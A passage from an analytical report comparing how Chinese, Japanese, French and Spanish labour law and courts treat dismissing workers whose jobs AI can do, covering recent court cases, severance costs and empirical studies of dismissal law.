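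The courts also found that a 40% pay cut wasn't a reasonable offer. It is unclear how small a cut would have been reasonable. If the new position was worth 15,000 yuan a month to the company, it would have overpaid Zhou by 10,000 yuan a month by keeping him there on his old salary. After about 26 months, the total overpayment would have exceeded the sum the court ordered it to pay.

That sum was 261,695 yuan, according to *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026), a post by the Chinese news account 新闻日日睇. It is exactly 50,000 yuan less than the company's first offer, so Zhou appears to have ended up worse off after over a year of litigation.

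The award more likely came on top of ordinary severance pay, since EHangzhou mentions "additional compensation" and ACS's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* refers to "extra compensation". The 50,000 yuan gap between the offer and the award is exactly two months of Zhou's salary. Chinese law doubles severance after an unlawful dismissal, so if Zhou's severance was 261,695 yuan, the company had offered him that plus two months' pay, and the court ordered it to pay the same severance again. Zhou would then have received at least 523,390 yuan in total. This is an inference from the figures, but it would also explain why the company kept fighting the case.

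Severance pay of 261,695 yuan implies about ten years of service, although Zhou joined the company only in November 2022. 张, 沈 and colleagues (2026) report in *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”*, a Zhejiang Daily article, that Zhou had worked for a financial company in Hangzhou, which moved him to its new technology subsidiary in 2022. This may explain the amount, because Chinese rules generally count earlier service when an employer arranges such a move. Without the earlier service, even double severance would have been only about 125,000 yuan.

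Alternatively, 261,695 yuan may have been the whole double payment, for about five years of service. In that case, Zhou turned down a company offer larger than what the law entitled him to even for an unlawful dismissal.

### The Guangzhou judge's test

Wei had worked as a graphic designer at a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when the company introduced an AI drawing system and abolished Wei's post. It created a new position for designers who handle whole projects. The company said it had offered Wei this position orally but had no evidence, and Wei told the court that such an offer would have been welcome. The company could prove only that it had discussed severance pay with Wei.

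The arbitrators found the dismissal lawful, according to the China Youth Daily article *公司以“AI替岗”为由裁员 劳动者被判获双倍赔偿* (许, 2026). A district court reversed their finding, and the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the reversal in a decision it made public in June 2026.

Chen Shiyuan, one of the court's judges, set out a test more favourable to employers than the Beijing reasoning. 赵, 陈 and 张 (2026), in *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了*, report her view that courts can't give one answer for all AI replacement. She says courts should ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry has become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should also ask whether the job's function has substantially and permanently disappeared, and whether training or a transfer could keep the contract going. Wei's employer failed because it still needed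 designers and had chosen to reorganise.

A dismissal could pass this test in principle. For example, if all the customers of an agency that transcribes recordings by hand switched to automatic transcription, the agency's work would disappear whether or not it ever bought an AI system, and it might have no other work to offer. A hospital that replaces its own typists with software is in a very different position. The agency would still have to negotiate with its staff before dismissing anyone.

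Employers will find it harder to show unforeseeability as time passes. An employer who hired a transcriber in 2012 can say that neither side expected AI to do the job, but that claim would be hard to make about a transcriber hired in 2025. If courts take this condition literally, employers will have a better chance of using the clause to dismiss long-serving workers than recent recruits.

Legal experts disagree about whether the clause suits AI. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher whom 许 quotes, thinks it fits poorly because AI replacement comes from industrial upgrading rather than an outside shock. Yin wants the law to give firms explicit duties to resettle displaced workers, and considers regular training more useful than negotiations over a change of post. The Shanghai lawyer Hong Guibin thinks the law has no gap and that the difficulty is the familiar one of applying it to new technology.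 The Guangzhou case gives Yin's side some support, since arbitrators and judges reached opposite results on the same facts.

### The Yantai cashier and the need for real negotiation

In the most recent case, a company in Yantai had employed Kang as a cashier since August 2015, on an open-ended contract from 2019. In September 2024 it said that its increasingly automated finance system made the post unnecessary. It also said that Kang was unsuitable for any of its vacancies, although it had not given Kang any training or a trial in another post. It dismissed Kang under Article 40(3) and paid severance and notice pay.

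水母网's *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), a local news report from November, says that Kang won at arbitration and in court. The company's contracts and resolutions showed how it had decided to change its business, but not that the new system had directly and necessarily eliminated the post. Other finance staff were still working. The company had judged Kang unsuitable before the talks began and then said it would not pursue a transfer, so in the court's view it had negotiated only over Kang's departure. Even its trade union had objected in writing that the company had skipped the required negotiation. The court ordered the company to pay a further 78,000 yuan.

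This reasoning depends less on whether AI is an outside event than on what the employer can prove. An employer who reads it closely will document what the software does, record every vacancy and offer training before deciding that someone is unsuitable. Some of this will be for show, but a firm that has to look for vacancies may occasionally find one for the worker.

### Mass layoffs under Article 41

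Firms that cut many jobs at once can use Article 41 instead. It applies when a firm needs to dismiss at least 20 people, or a smaller number who make up at least 10% of its staff. One of the article's grounds for dismissal is "major technological innovation". Taylor Wessing mentions Article 41 as a possible route for employers who need to cut jobs to save costs.

Technological innovation justifies layoffs only if the firm still needs to cut staff after changing workers' contracts, a condition that summaries tend to omit. The firm therefore has to try reassigning people first. It must also explain the situation to the trade union or all its staff 30 days in advance, listen to their views and report its plan to the labour authority, though it does not need the authority's approval. Severance pay is the same as for an individual dismissal.

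Together, the two articles give firms close to the layoff threshold a reason to wait until they can dismiss a whole group. A company with 1,000 employees that wants to replace one translator with AI will struggle to do so lawfully unless the translator agrees to leave, but if it wants to replace 20, the Law provides a ground that may apply. For a company with 50 employees, the threshold is five. Article 41 also requires firms to give priority to keeping workers who have open-ended or long fixed-term contracts, or who are the only earner in a household with children or elderly dependants.

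It is uncertain whether a subscription to a language model would count as a major technological innovation. A firm that rebuilt its claims department around AI would have a stronger case than one that gave its remaining staff a chatbot.

Article 41 also complicates the Guangzhou test. Chen said that objective circumstances exclude the situations that Article 41 lists for mass layoffs. If that exclusion covers technological innovation, AI could never satisfy Article 40(3), and asking whether it was irresistible would have little point. One way to resolve this is to apply Article 41 to technology that a firm introduces itself and Article 40(3) to outside technology that destroys the firm's market.

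### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Article 87 sets compensation for an unlawful dismissal at twice the statutory severance pay, so an employer who has already paid severance pays roughly the same amount again. Wei's employer had paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in notice pay, and the court added about 35,000. The total of 76,000 yuan was roughly nine months of Wei's pay, which is how long the company would take to recover it if AI could do all of Wei's work almost for free.

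The table applies these rules to the earlier worked example, in which AI initially costs as much as the worker and gets 30% cheaper every year. It includes a month's notice pay in every case and assumes that an employer who breaks the law always has to pay.

| Years of service | Lawful dismissal (months' pay) | Unlawful dismissal (months' pay) | Delay if lawful (months) | Delay if unlawful (months) |
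|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| 15 | 16 | 31 | 8 | 16 |

Unlawfully dismissing someone with Liu's length of service costs a firm about as much as the average job cut in a large German restructuring. If the worker joined only two years ago, the cost hardly affects when the firm dismisses them. The table leaves out the severance pay that builds up while the firm waits, which adds two months' pay a year to the cost of an unlawful dismissal. With this included, the firm would dismiss the ten-year worker after less than four months instead of ten.

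The expected cost is lower still if some workers don't sue or don't win. If half of dismissed workers sue and four in five of those succeed, the firm can expect to pay 40% of the second severance payment, or about 14,000 yuan in a case like Wei's.

Article 47 makes highly paid workers cheap to dismiss relative to their salaries. For anyone earning more than three times the local average wage, the Law caps the monthly wage used to calculate severance at three times that average and the service counted at 12 years. A firm that replaces an expensive specialist with AI may save more than it would by replacing a lower-paid worker, while paying severance worth fewer months of the person's salary.

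Most employers would probably prefer to end the contract by agreement, which Article 36 allows. A worker who is sure of winning has no financial reason to accept much less than double severance, but one who can't afford to wait may settle for little more than the ordinary amount. If the likely reading of Zhou's figures is right, his employer's offer was near the bottom of this range.

### The option of getting the job back

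Under Article 48, an unlawfully dismissed worker can demand that the contract continue instead of accepting compensation, and the employer must comply unless performance is no longer possible. An employer who has installed AI would probably argue that the job no longer exists. That argument will be hard to maintain if the employer has just lost under Article 40(3) on the ground that the contract could still be performed, as happened in Hangzhou and Guangzhou.

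Courts do order reinstatement. IT之家's *员工用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院认定公司违法解约* (2026), a technology news article, reports that a Beijing insurer dismissed an in-house lawyer, Wu, in 2024 for uploading internal audit data to an outside AI platform. A manager had recommended the tool, and no company rule prohibited it. In a decision reported in October 2026, the court cancelled the dismissal, ordered the contract to continue and awarded Wu lost wages and bonuses. Wu's job still existed, though, so the case doesn't show what a court would do if AI had taken it over.

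Reinstatement would change the firm's costs considerably. Suppose a worker with ten years of service wins after 15 months, about as long as Zhou's dispute lasted. Double severance and notice pay would cost the firm 21 months' pay. If the worker instead returns with full back pay, the firm owes 15 months' pay immediately and must keep paying a salary for work that AI already does. After six more months, reinstatement costs more than compensation.

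The threat of returning should therefore give workers considerable leverage in negotiations, especially long-serving workers in well-paid jobs. Yet all four workers in the AI replacement cases asked for money instead. A worker who needs a new job quickly can't easily hold out more than a year for the old one.

### Whether China has banned AI layoffs

Bloomberg's *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou court said of its own decision that companies can't unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress. The headline is close to the court's statement, and Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) uses similar terms. This is a fair summary of Zhou's case but too broad as a description of Chinese law.

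The courts rejected the use of Article 40(3) to dismiss an individual because the firm has chosen a cheaper technology. This restricts employers more than French law does, since France lists technological change among the economic reasons for dismissal. But a Chinese firm can still pay workers to leave by agreement or use Article 41. It can also let a fixed-term contract expire and pay severance, although a worker who has completed two such contracts can generally insist on an open-ended one. The rulings also do not prevent hiring freezes or quiet layoffs. An employer that ignores the rulings usually has to pay an amount it can calculate in advance, unless the worker asks for the job back.

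A more accurate headline would be "China has made it more expensive to dismiss individual workers because of AI." Even this may exaggerate how much changed in 2026, because the statute and its penalties are much older than the four cases. The cases mainly reduced employers' chances of avoiding the higher payment.

### How much weight the published cases carry

Chinese courts don't have to follow one another's decisions the way American or British courts do. The Supreme People's Court issues "guiding cases" that lower courts are supposed to take into account, but local courts and, in Beijing, the labour bureau published these four cases. The Beijing and Hangzhou cases are "typical cases", which authorities publish to show employers, workers and lower courts how they think the law should work. Caixin's term "significant precedent" is accurate only in this looser sense.

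A judge in another province could therefore disagree with the Hangzhou court. A district judge in Hangzhou is less likely to, because that court would hear the appeal. In Beijing, the 2024 definition of objective circumstances probably matters more than Liu's case, since it covers the whole city and the high court and the arbitration commission issued it jointly. The four results also agree, which should encourage arbitrators elsewhere to rule the same way.

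The cases are weaker evidence of how dismissed workers usually fare. Authorities choose which decisions to publicise, and the Hangzhou court released Zhou's case, along with others on protecting workers and AI companies, just before International Workers' Day. 张 and colleagues searched a national database of judgments and found only 12 disputes about AI replacement, whereas Hangzhou's courts alone handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, according to Sixth Tone. The low number is weak evidence of how often Chinese firms replace people with AI, because the database doesn't contain every judgment and excludes disputes that end in a settlement or at arbitration. Employers may also give another reason for the dismissal, as Zhou's did.

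### The government's policy on AI and jobs

In January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised an official document on AI and employment, according to Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026). In July, the ministry and three other agencies issued a plan for using AI in human resources and social security. The plan called for a system to assess AI's effects on jobs and for more training in AI skills, according to a business news report, 每日经济新闻's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026).

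On 23 October the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a fuller response, an opinion on AI and employment. This is probably the promised document, although the ministry didn't issue it. The text, reproduced in 中国政府网's *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), does not change severance pay, the worker's remedies or the grounds for dismissal.

The part of the opinion closest to dismissal law encourages firms to try a "buffer period" before unemployment, in which a firm introducing AI on a large scale would tell affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The opinion also calls for AI to go first into jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and for caution about how widely and quickly labour-intensive industries adopt it. When officials review certain AI projects that could cause heavy job losses, they are to assess that risk.

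Because the opinion only encourages buffer periods, a worker probably can't sue an employer for failing to provide one. Even a compulsory buffer might not delay replacement much, since a firm could warn workers while it was still testing the AI system. But it would help workers, who could retrain or look for another job while still being paid. An arbitrator might come to see a missing buffer as a sign that the employer hadn't seriously tried to keep the worker, though nothing in the opinion requires this.

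The government wants to soften job losses without discouraging AI. 祝 (2026), in *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措*, reports that at a briefing on 3 November, an official of the national planning agency promised to monitor the risk to jobs more closely and improve social insurance. The official also set out plans to extend the use of AI, giving priority to dangerous and exhausting work such as mining.

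## Japan's dismissal-abuse doctrine

Under Japan's dismissal-abuse doctrine, an abusive dismissal has no legal effect, so the employment contract continues and the worker's wages keep accruing. A Chinese employer, by contrast, can usually calculate in advance what an unlawful dismissal will cost. The doctrine makes it risky for Japanese employers to dismiss people on the grounds that AI can do their work, but they have unusually wide powers to move staff to other jobs.

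### From the 1975 judgment to Article 16

Japan's Civil Code lets either side end an open-ended employment contract at any time, much like American at-will employment. After the Second World War, when losing a job caused exceptional hardship, lower courts began to treat dismissal without a good reason as an abuse of that right. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach on 25 April 1975, in a case against the salt maker Nihon Shokuen Seizo. A dismissal needed "objectively reasonable grounds that are socially acceptable", in the translation by the law firm Nishimura & Asahi.

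In January 1977 the Court added that a dismissal for a reason listed in the company's work rules can still be void if it is grossly unreasonable in the circumstances. A company therefore gains little by adding a rule that it may dismiss people whose work AI takes over.

Parliament put the doctrine into the Labour Standards Act in 2003 and moved it to Article 16 of the Labour Contracts Act when it passed that law in 2007. In the English version on Japanese Law Translation, a dismissal is invalid if it lacks objectively reasonable grounds and isn't "appropriate in general societal terms". In practice an employer has to satisfy both conditions, according to the practitioner guide Legal 500, although the "and", read literally, would void only dismissals that fail both.

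### The four factors and a profitable firm

Article 16 doesn't define a good economic reason for dismissal, so courts use four factors that judges developed in the 1970s. They ask whether the firm needed to cut staff, whether it tried to avoid dismissals, whether it chose fairly whom to dismiss, and whether it followed a proper procedure, including consulting the workers or their union.

Suppose a profitable insurer with 2,000 employees wants AI to replace the 30 people who process its invoices. Its biggest problem is proving that it needs to cut staff. *The Economic Costs of Court Decisions Concerning Dismissals in Japan* (Okudaira, 2009) cites the economist Fumio Ohtake, who reviewed published rulings and found that courts rigorously required evidence of falling sales in the previous financial year. The insurer has no such evidence. It can truthfully argue that the invoice department no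 longer needs 30 people, but a court may answer that the company as a whole still needs staff.

A court would expect the insurer to show that it tried to avoid dismissals by stopping recruitment, moving people to other departments, lending them to related companies and inviting volunteers for early retirement. These steps take time, and the volunteers may be the people the insurer most wants to keep. A profitable company with 2,000 employees probably has vacancies, so it would need a good explanation for not filling them with some of the 30 employees.

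Fair selection is difficult if the insurer rotates its staff, because one of the 30 may have arrived from the sales department last April. If the company dismisses everyone working in the department when the AI system arrives, a court could reasonably ask why it didn't compare them with colleagues on the same kind of contract. Consultation is the easiest factor to satisfy, because the insurer has to explain its plan and listen to objections, which is much less of a burden than a hiring freeze.

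Courts disagree about how much it matters if an employer fails one of the four factors. Until the 1990s, they generally required employers to satisfy all four, and the insurer would almost certainly have lost. From the late 1990s, the Tokyo District Court applied the factors more loosely. In 2000 it accepted that the publisher Meiji Shoin had tried to avoid dismissals, even though the company had hired new employees around the same time. An insurer that recruits software engineers while dismissing clerks could cite that case in its defence.

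Judges in Osaka were much stricter with employers, and workers there won about 85% of published economic dismissal cases in the ten years to 2000. Workers must sue where the company or workplace is located, so the same dismissal plan could have been a reasonable risk in one city but not in the other. These figures are old, but they show how much discretion the four factors leave to judges.

### What a void dismissal costs

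When a court finds a dismissal void, the worker is still an employee. In *Terminating permanent employees in Japan*, the lawyers Amemiya, Schultz and Ishii warn foreign employers that courts often reinstate workers and sometimes also award back pay.

In the earlier example, where a worker costs 60,000 a year, the firm owes up to 90,000 in back pay if the worker wins after 18 months. It must then take the worker back or persuade them to leave. If it has no useful work for them, it would pay up to 80 months' pay for a resignation, which is the present value of the wages it otherwise expects to pay them. If they can move to a role like that in the earlier training example, the most it would pay falls to 20 months' pay.

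Neither figure is a legal ceiling. The total cost depends on how long the case lasts, what other work the firm has, and what the worker will accept. If a worker is 15 years from retirement and determined to stay, and the employer has no other work for them, the cost could exceed ten years' pay. Most workers would presumably settle for far less, especially if they have found another job, but the employer can't know whether a particular worker will when it decides to dismiss them.

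Few labour disputes in Japan reach court. *Employment Protection and Productivity* (Okudaira, Takizawa and Tsuru, 2011) cites about 3,000 new labour cases in Japan in 1998, compared with 600,000 in Germany. In 2001 Japan introduced a simpler system for individual disputes. It handled about 300,000 cases at its initial stage in 2013, and 27% of them concerned dismissal. An employer that dismisses 30 people at once can therefore expect complaints, but perhaps only a few lawsuits.

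### The debate over a money settlement

The government has spent more than a decade considering whether to let a payment end the employment contract after a void dismissal. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's chronology begins with a panel of 22 academics, lawyers, and union and employer representatives, which met from October 2015 to May 2017. Six legal scholars then worked on the technical design from 2018 to 2022. They left it to the Labour Policy Council, which advises the minister, to consider whether to introduce the system.

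Under the design in the scholars' draft report, only the worker could request the payment, through a lawsuit or a labour tribunal, and the contract would end when the employer paid. The amount could depend on pay, length of service, age and the time reasonably needed to find another job. Lawmakers could also set upper and lower limits.

This would help workers who want to leave with a guaranteed sum more than it would help employers, who couldn't force anyone to take the money. Back pay would remain a separate debt, so a cap on the settlement wouldn't limit the total bill. Still, a published formula would give both sides a reference point in negotiations and help employers planning dismissals estimate the cost more accurately.

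German experience suggests that such a reference point can matter more than the formal remedy. A summary of interviews with foreign experts, which the ministry published in November 2025, describes German law as favouring continuation of the job. Yet according to the summary, most disputes end in a court settlement, with the amount often starting from half a month's pay per year of service. For someone with ten years of service, that is five months' pay. If a Japanese case lasted 18 months and the worker received full back pay, the back pay alone would be more than three times the German sum.

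Unions and employers still disagreed widely in January 2025, according to the careers site Career Connection. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's agenda, *第205回 労働政策審議会労働条件分科会 議事次第* (2025), shows that a subcommittee of the Labour Policy Council received the foreign interviews, a survey of workers and an analysis of conciliation cases on 18 November 2025. Any new remedy would still need the council's agreement and then legislation, so the old remedy will almost certainly apply to employers planning AI dismissals in 2026.

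### The power to reassign staff

Many Japanese companies hire regular employees, particularly for office work, without promising them a specific job. Their work rules usually contain a general clause that lets the company transfer staff for business reasons. In the 1986 Toa Paint case, the Supreme Court held that a transfer is abusive if the business doesn't need it, if the employer has an improper motive, or if it harms the worker far more than they should have to accept.

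These limits leave employers considerable freedom. When Nissan reorganised production at its Murayama plant, it moved machinists with 17 to 24 years' experience to assembly work. The machinists argued that their long service had made machining part of their contracts. The Supreme Court upheld the transfers in 1989.

The insurer in the example could therefore use AI to process its invoices and order the 30 clerks into customer service or sales. If those departments would otherwise have recruited 30 people, the insurer saves the recruits' wages without dismissing anyone. The power to transfer staff also makes dismissal harder to justify, because a court will ask why the employer didn't transfer them instead.

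### Contracts for a specific job

The balance changes when a contract limits the worker to a particular job. In 2001 a welfare equipment centre in Shiga Prefecture hired a technician to modify and make equipment for its users. For 18 years he was the only technician there who could weld. Demand then fell to a few modifications a year, and in 2019 the employer moved him to facility management without his consent.

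Two lower courts found an implied agreement that a worker would do only technical work, but they upheld his transfer to a different job because it saved him from dismissal. On 26 April 2024 the Supreme Court rejected this reasoning and held that an employer that has agreed to limit a worker's job can't order the worker into a different one without consent, even if the original job is disappearing. The Court sent the case back for a decision on damages.

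Such agreements are becoming easier to prove. Since April 2024, employers have had to state the range of work and workplaces to which they may later move a new employee. The Kansai Economic Federation, an employers' organisation, reported in December 2025 that job-based personnel systems were spreading.

The ruling doesn't by itself make it lawful to dismiss a specialist whose work AI can do. The four factors still apply, and an employer should at least offer another post. But a translator who refuses a reasonable offer of sales work has a weaker claim that the employer failed to avoid dismissal. The employer can also order the translator into fewer posts. In its employment guidelines, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare describes companies that hire for a specific post and dismiss the worker when that post becomes redundant. These companies follow a fixed procedure and offer money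 and help with finding a job. The ministry calls this description a generalisation, and Japanese judges would still assess each dismissal on its facts.

Job-specific contracts therefore probably make AI dismissals somewhat easier and reassignment harder. An employer with general contracts can move a whole department in April, but one with specialists has to negotiate with each specialist. Much also depends on how broadly the contract defines the job. Checking machine translations may count as translation, but training customers to use the software probably doesn't. A specialist who refuses a transfer gains bargaining power while the employer needs their cooperation, but may lose the job if the employer can show that no suitable work remains.

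### Pressing workers to resign

An employer that can't safely dismiss people may offer them money to resign, often through an early-retirement programme. This is lawful if workers are free to refuse. Once a worker has clearly refused, persistent pressure can become a tort, entitling them to damages. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to two teachers in Shimonoseki after education officials had called them in more than ten times to urge them to retire.

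Employers also can't use transfers to punish workers for staying. Moving a clerk to an empty room with no work, in the hope that they will quit, would fail the Toa Paint test because the motive is improper. A worker may be able to cancel a resignation that the employer obtained through threats or a serious misunderstanding. If the insurer has no valid grounds for dismissal but tells its clerks that they will certainly be dismissed unless they sign a resignation, it may still be bound by their contracts and face claims for back pay.

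Damages for merely pressuring a worker to resign are usually small compared with the cost of a failed dismissal, so employers have a reason to keep asking, at least until the worker refuses. Workers therefore protect themselves most clearly by refusing explicitly and not signing anything.

### No known Japanese ruling on AI dismissals

There seems to be no official guidance in Japan, and no published judgment from 2025 or 2026, on whether an employer may dismiss someone because AI can do the job. The recent cases in *Judgments and Orders*, Japan Labor Issues' series of commentaries on major rulings, include those of the Shiga technician and a retiree whose employer refused to renew a fixed-term contract. The technician's case is the closest precedent because his work had largely disappeared, but he challenged a transfer, not a dismissal.

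Japanese companies may be replacing labour with AI despite the lack of rulings. They can reassign staff, leave vacancies unfilled or pay employees to resign, without necessarily prompting a court judgment. The Kansai Economic Federation describes a persistent labour shortage, which makes it easier to find other work for existing staff.

### How court decisions affected jobs and productivity

Researchers can measure the doctrine's effects by comparing courts. Okudaira did this using the rotation of Japan's judges, who usually move to a new post every three to five years but apply the same national law everywhere. Directly comparing Tokyo with Osaka would be misleading, because their economies differ and judges may favour workers when jobs are scarce.

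Her main data were 260 published economic dismissal cases from 1950 to 2000, which Ohtake had compiled. To estimate how far each judge leaned towards workers, she used a larger set of 1,727 dismissal cases and excluded the judge's rulings in the prefecture under study. The arrival of stricter or more lenient judges changed workers' success rates in ways that local economic conditions hadn't caused. She compared these changes with job creation and destruction in each prefecture between 1985 and 2000.

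A 10% increase in workers' success rate in court over the previous ten years reduced job creation by 1.2 to 3.7% and job destruction by 0.9 to 2.7%. The effects were concentrated in manufacturing and among women in services. Okudaira couldn't statistically distinguish the effect on job creation from the effect on job destruction, so the study provides no clear evidence that pro-worker rulings raised or lowered total employment. An earlier version of the study suggested that the employment rate fell by about 1.5% in prefectures where pro-worker rulings outnumbered pro-employer ones in a given year.

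Changes in the success rate over one, three or five years had no significant effect. Okudaira suggests that firms don't know which judge they will face and so plan for the worst outcome in the local record. If she is right, one employer-friendly ruling on AI would have little effect on hiring or firing, particularly in places like Osaka, where workers have a long record of winning.

The method depends on judges' transfers being unrelated to local labour markets. Okudaira checked 160 transfers and found no sign that pro-worker judges moved to prefectures with particular economic conditions. But the lasting gap between Tokyo and Osaka suggests that judges with similar views tend to gather in the same regions, so the transfers weren't completely random.

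Okudaira, Takizawa and Tsuru studied productivity at firms with at least 50 employees from 1994 to 2002. When workers' success rate over three years rose by ten percentage points, growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) fell by about 0.2%, and growth in labour productivity fell by about 0.4%. The period was too short to use judges' transfers, so the estimates rely on controls for local economic conditions and are weaker evidence of cause and effect. It is also odd that a three-year record affected productivity here when it had no significant effect on job creation in Okudaira's study.

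The results for capital, which bear more directly on automation, give only weak evidence that strict courts pushed firms to replace workers with machines. If they had, capital per worker should have risen. In the main estimates it didn't rise significantly, and investment fell. With the three-year measure, capital per worker did rise, but investment fell relative to sales.

### What happened when Japan adopted robots

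Japan's experience with industrial robots shows that automation can increase employment in the industries that adopt it. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, used records of robot shipments from 1978 to 2017, including prices by use, such as welding and assembly. Welding robots became much cheaper, which benefited carmakers and other transport manufacturers. Electronics manufacturers gained less because they relied on assembly robots, whose prices fell less.

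Adachi and colleagues compared industries and estimated that a 1% fall in robot prices increased robot adoption by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. Robots took over some tasks, but they also reduced costs and let manufacturers produce and sell more. The results held when the researchers excluded the industries that used the most robots, whose own demand might have influenced prices.

A comparison of local labour markets in Japan found that one additional robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%, whereas a similar American study by Acemoglu and Restrepo found a fall of 1.6%. The Japanese gain was mainly in manufacturing, with little sign of extra jobs in other sectors.

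Dismissal law gave Japanese firms a stronger reason to find new work for staff whom robots displaced, but Adachi and colleagues didn't test whether this explains the difference. They point out in a column for the research institute RIETI that Japan also adopted robots unusually early and made them at home. The comparison with office AI is also uncertain, because cheaper welding helped manufacturers sell more cars, whereas an insurer may gain few sales from processing invoices more cheaply. Displaced clerks would then depend on vacancies in other departments.

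## Whether technology is a valid reason for dismissal in Europe

European Union law lets each country decide what counts as a valid reason for making an individual worker redundant. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives workers a right to protection against unjustified dismissal, but only in accordance with EU and national law, and the redundancy directive covers the procedure for group redundancies. The AI Act doesn't stop employers from abolishing a post because of AI, as The Next Web's *China has decided that firing a worker because an AI can do* (2026) points out.

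A hypothetical case helps compare the national rules. A profitable company with 200 employees employs a 40-year-old translator who joined ten years ago. A language model now translates the company's manuals, and a colleague spends an hour a day checking the translations. The company has lost no customers and could afford to keep the translator, but it would rather save the salary.

### France treats technology as a reason of its own

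The French Labour Code lists technological change as a cause of economic dismissal, along with economic difficulties, closure, and a reorganisation needed to keep the business competitive (French Business Law, *Article L1233-3*). The definition applies when an employer abolishes or transforms a job, or when the worker refuses a change to an essential part of the contract.

The translator's employer can cite technological change as grounds for dismissal even if the company isn't in economic difficulty. France's highest civil court held in 1995, in a case about the television-tube maker Thomson Vidéocolor, that a reorganisation unrelated to economic difficulties or technological change is valid only if it safeguards competitiveness. A reorganisation that stems from new technology therefore doesn't have to meet that test. Even where the test applies, the company's survival need not be at risk,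 according to a government answer from about 2009 on the Assemblée nationale's website. The court went further in 2006, when it accepted dismissals at the directory publisher Pages Jaunes, which was profitable but expected the internet to erode its older business. Under that ruling, which is part of a law course at the Université de Montpellier, the company need not be in any difficulty at the time of the dismissal.

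The post still counts as abolished even though a colleague spends an hour checking the work. LégiSocial quotes a ruling that an employer has abolished a post even if it passes the tasks to someone who remains. A judge might still question whether a subscription to a language model is a big enough change to count as technological, and the older rulings don't settle that.

The redeployment duty is the harder part for the employer. The employer may dismiss the translator only after making every effort to train and adapt them, and only if there is no suitable vacancy in France in the company or its group. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 12 au 26 février 2026* (2026), a trade union's legal bulletin, says the search must cover every company that the same person owns and runs. According to French Business Law's *Article L1233-4*, the employer must first look for a job of the same category and pay,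 and may offer a lower one only with the worker's express agreement. If the company has an opening for a technical writer that the translator could fill after a short course, the dismissal is unlawful even if the reason is valid. French courts don't expect an employer to train someone for an entirely different profession.

A lawful dismissal after ten years costs two and a half months' pay in severance. If a court finds the dismissal unjustified, it must award the worker another three to ten months' pay under a scale the government introduced in 2017. The scale reaches its maximum of 20 months' pay after 29 years of service. A judge can propose reinstatement, but either side can refuse it.

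There seems to be no published French ruling on dismissing an individual because of AI. Most disputes so far have concerned an earlier step, the introduction of AI tools. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* describes judges as fairly receptive to works councils that demand consultation before a tool is introduced. However, CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that in February 2026 a Paris court held that an employer could introduce Microsoft's Copilot assistant without this consultation.

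### Spain and the Las Palmas bot

Spain's Workers' Statute lets an employer dismiss someone for economic, technical, organisational or production reasons. Technical reasons include changes in the means or instruments of production. Adopting translation software seems to fit that description easily, but Mariscal Abogados' *Objective Dismissal Due to AI in Spain* warns that technology is not an independent ground. The employer has to connect it to one of the four statutory reasons.

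In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas ruled that replacing a person with software is not a technical reason for dismissal (Juzgado de lo Social de Las Palmas, 2019). The employee matched and collected payments in a customer accounts department. The court found that in 2017 she sent the consultancy Deloitte a list of her tasks, and in 2018 she recorded how long each one took. By the trial, a software bot was working from 17:15 to 06:00 on weekdays and around the clock at weekends, and the department had shrunk from nine people to six.

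The judge found the dismissal unfair for two main reasons. First, the statute refers to a change in the instruments that workers use, but here an instrument had replaced the worker. Second, the company had no problems beforehand and had created the surplus of staff itself by giving their work to a bot that could run for 392 hours a month. According to a passage in Laboral Social's copy of the judgment, automating purely to cut costs amounts to reducing the right to work in order to expand the freedom of enterprise.

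The first reason is weak. Most machines take over something that people did by hand, and in 2009 a higher court in Burgos had accepted the dismissal of a welder because robots did the work faster. The second is more serious, and it resembles the Hangzhou courts' view that adopting AI is the firm's own choice. It also has some support in Spanish Supreme Court rulings that outsourcing justifies dismissal if it helps secure the company's viability or competitiveness, but not if it is simply a way to increase profits. *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones (suspensivas y extintivas) de la plantilla* (Beltran de Heredia Ruiz, 2026) treats outsourcing as a close parallel to automation.

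The translator's employer would therefore argue that it is protecting its competitiveness. It could almost always make this argument because, as Beltran de Heredia Ruiz observes, a company can always become more competitive. He concludes that the Las Palmas approach doesn't fit the present statute and that only the legislature could add a stricter test for AI. Jurado Segovia (2020) notes in *Robotización/automatización y despido objetivo por causas técnicas (Art. 52 c ET)* that the judge had assumed from the outset that robots would destroy many jobs. That is a reasonable concern for a parliament, but it is of little use in deciding whether one employer had surplus staff.

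Higher courts have mostly accepted technology as a reason for dismissal. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz lists rulings that upheld dismissals after employers introduced software for drawing plans (Catalonia, 2020) and managing data (Andalusia, 2023), and none of them applied a special rule for automation. But employers still have to show that the number of dismissals is proportionate. In October 2019 a Madrid court ruled against a printing company that had replaced three machines with two faster ones and dismissed nine people from the section. The court found this disproportionate because the two machines still needed operators, and higher output might require more of them.

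### Two Spanish AI cases with opposite results

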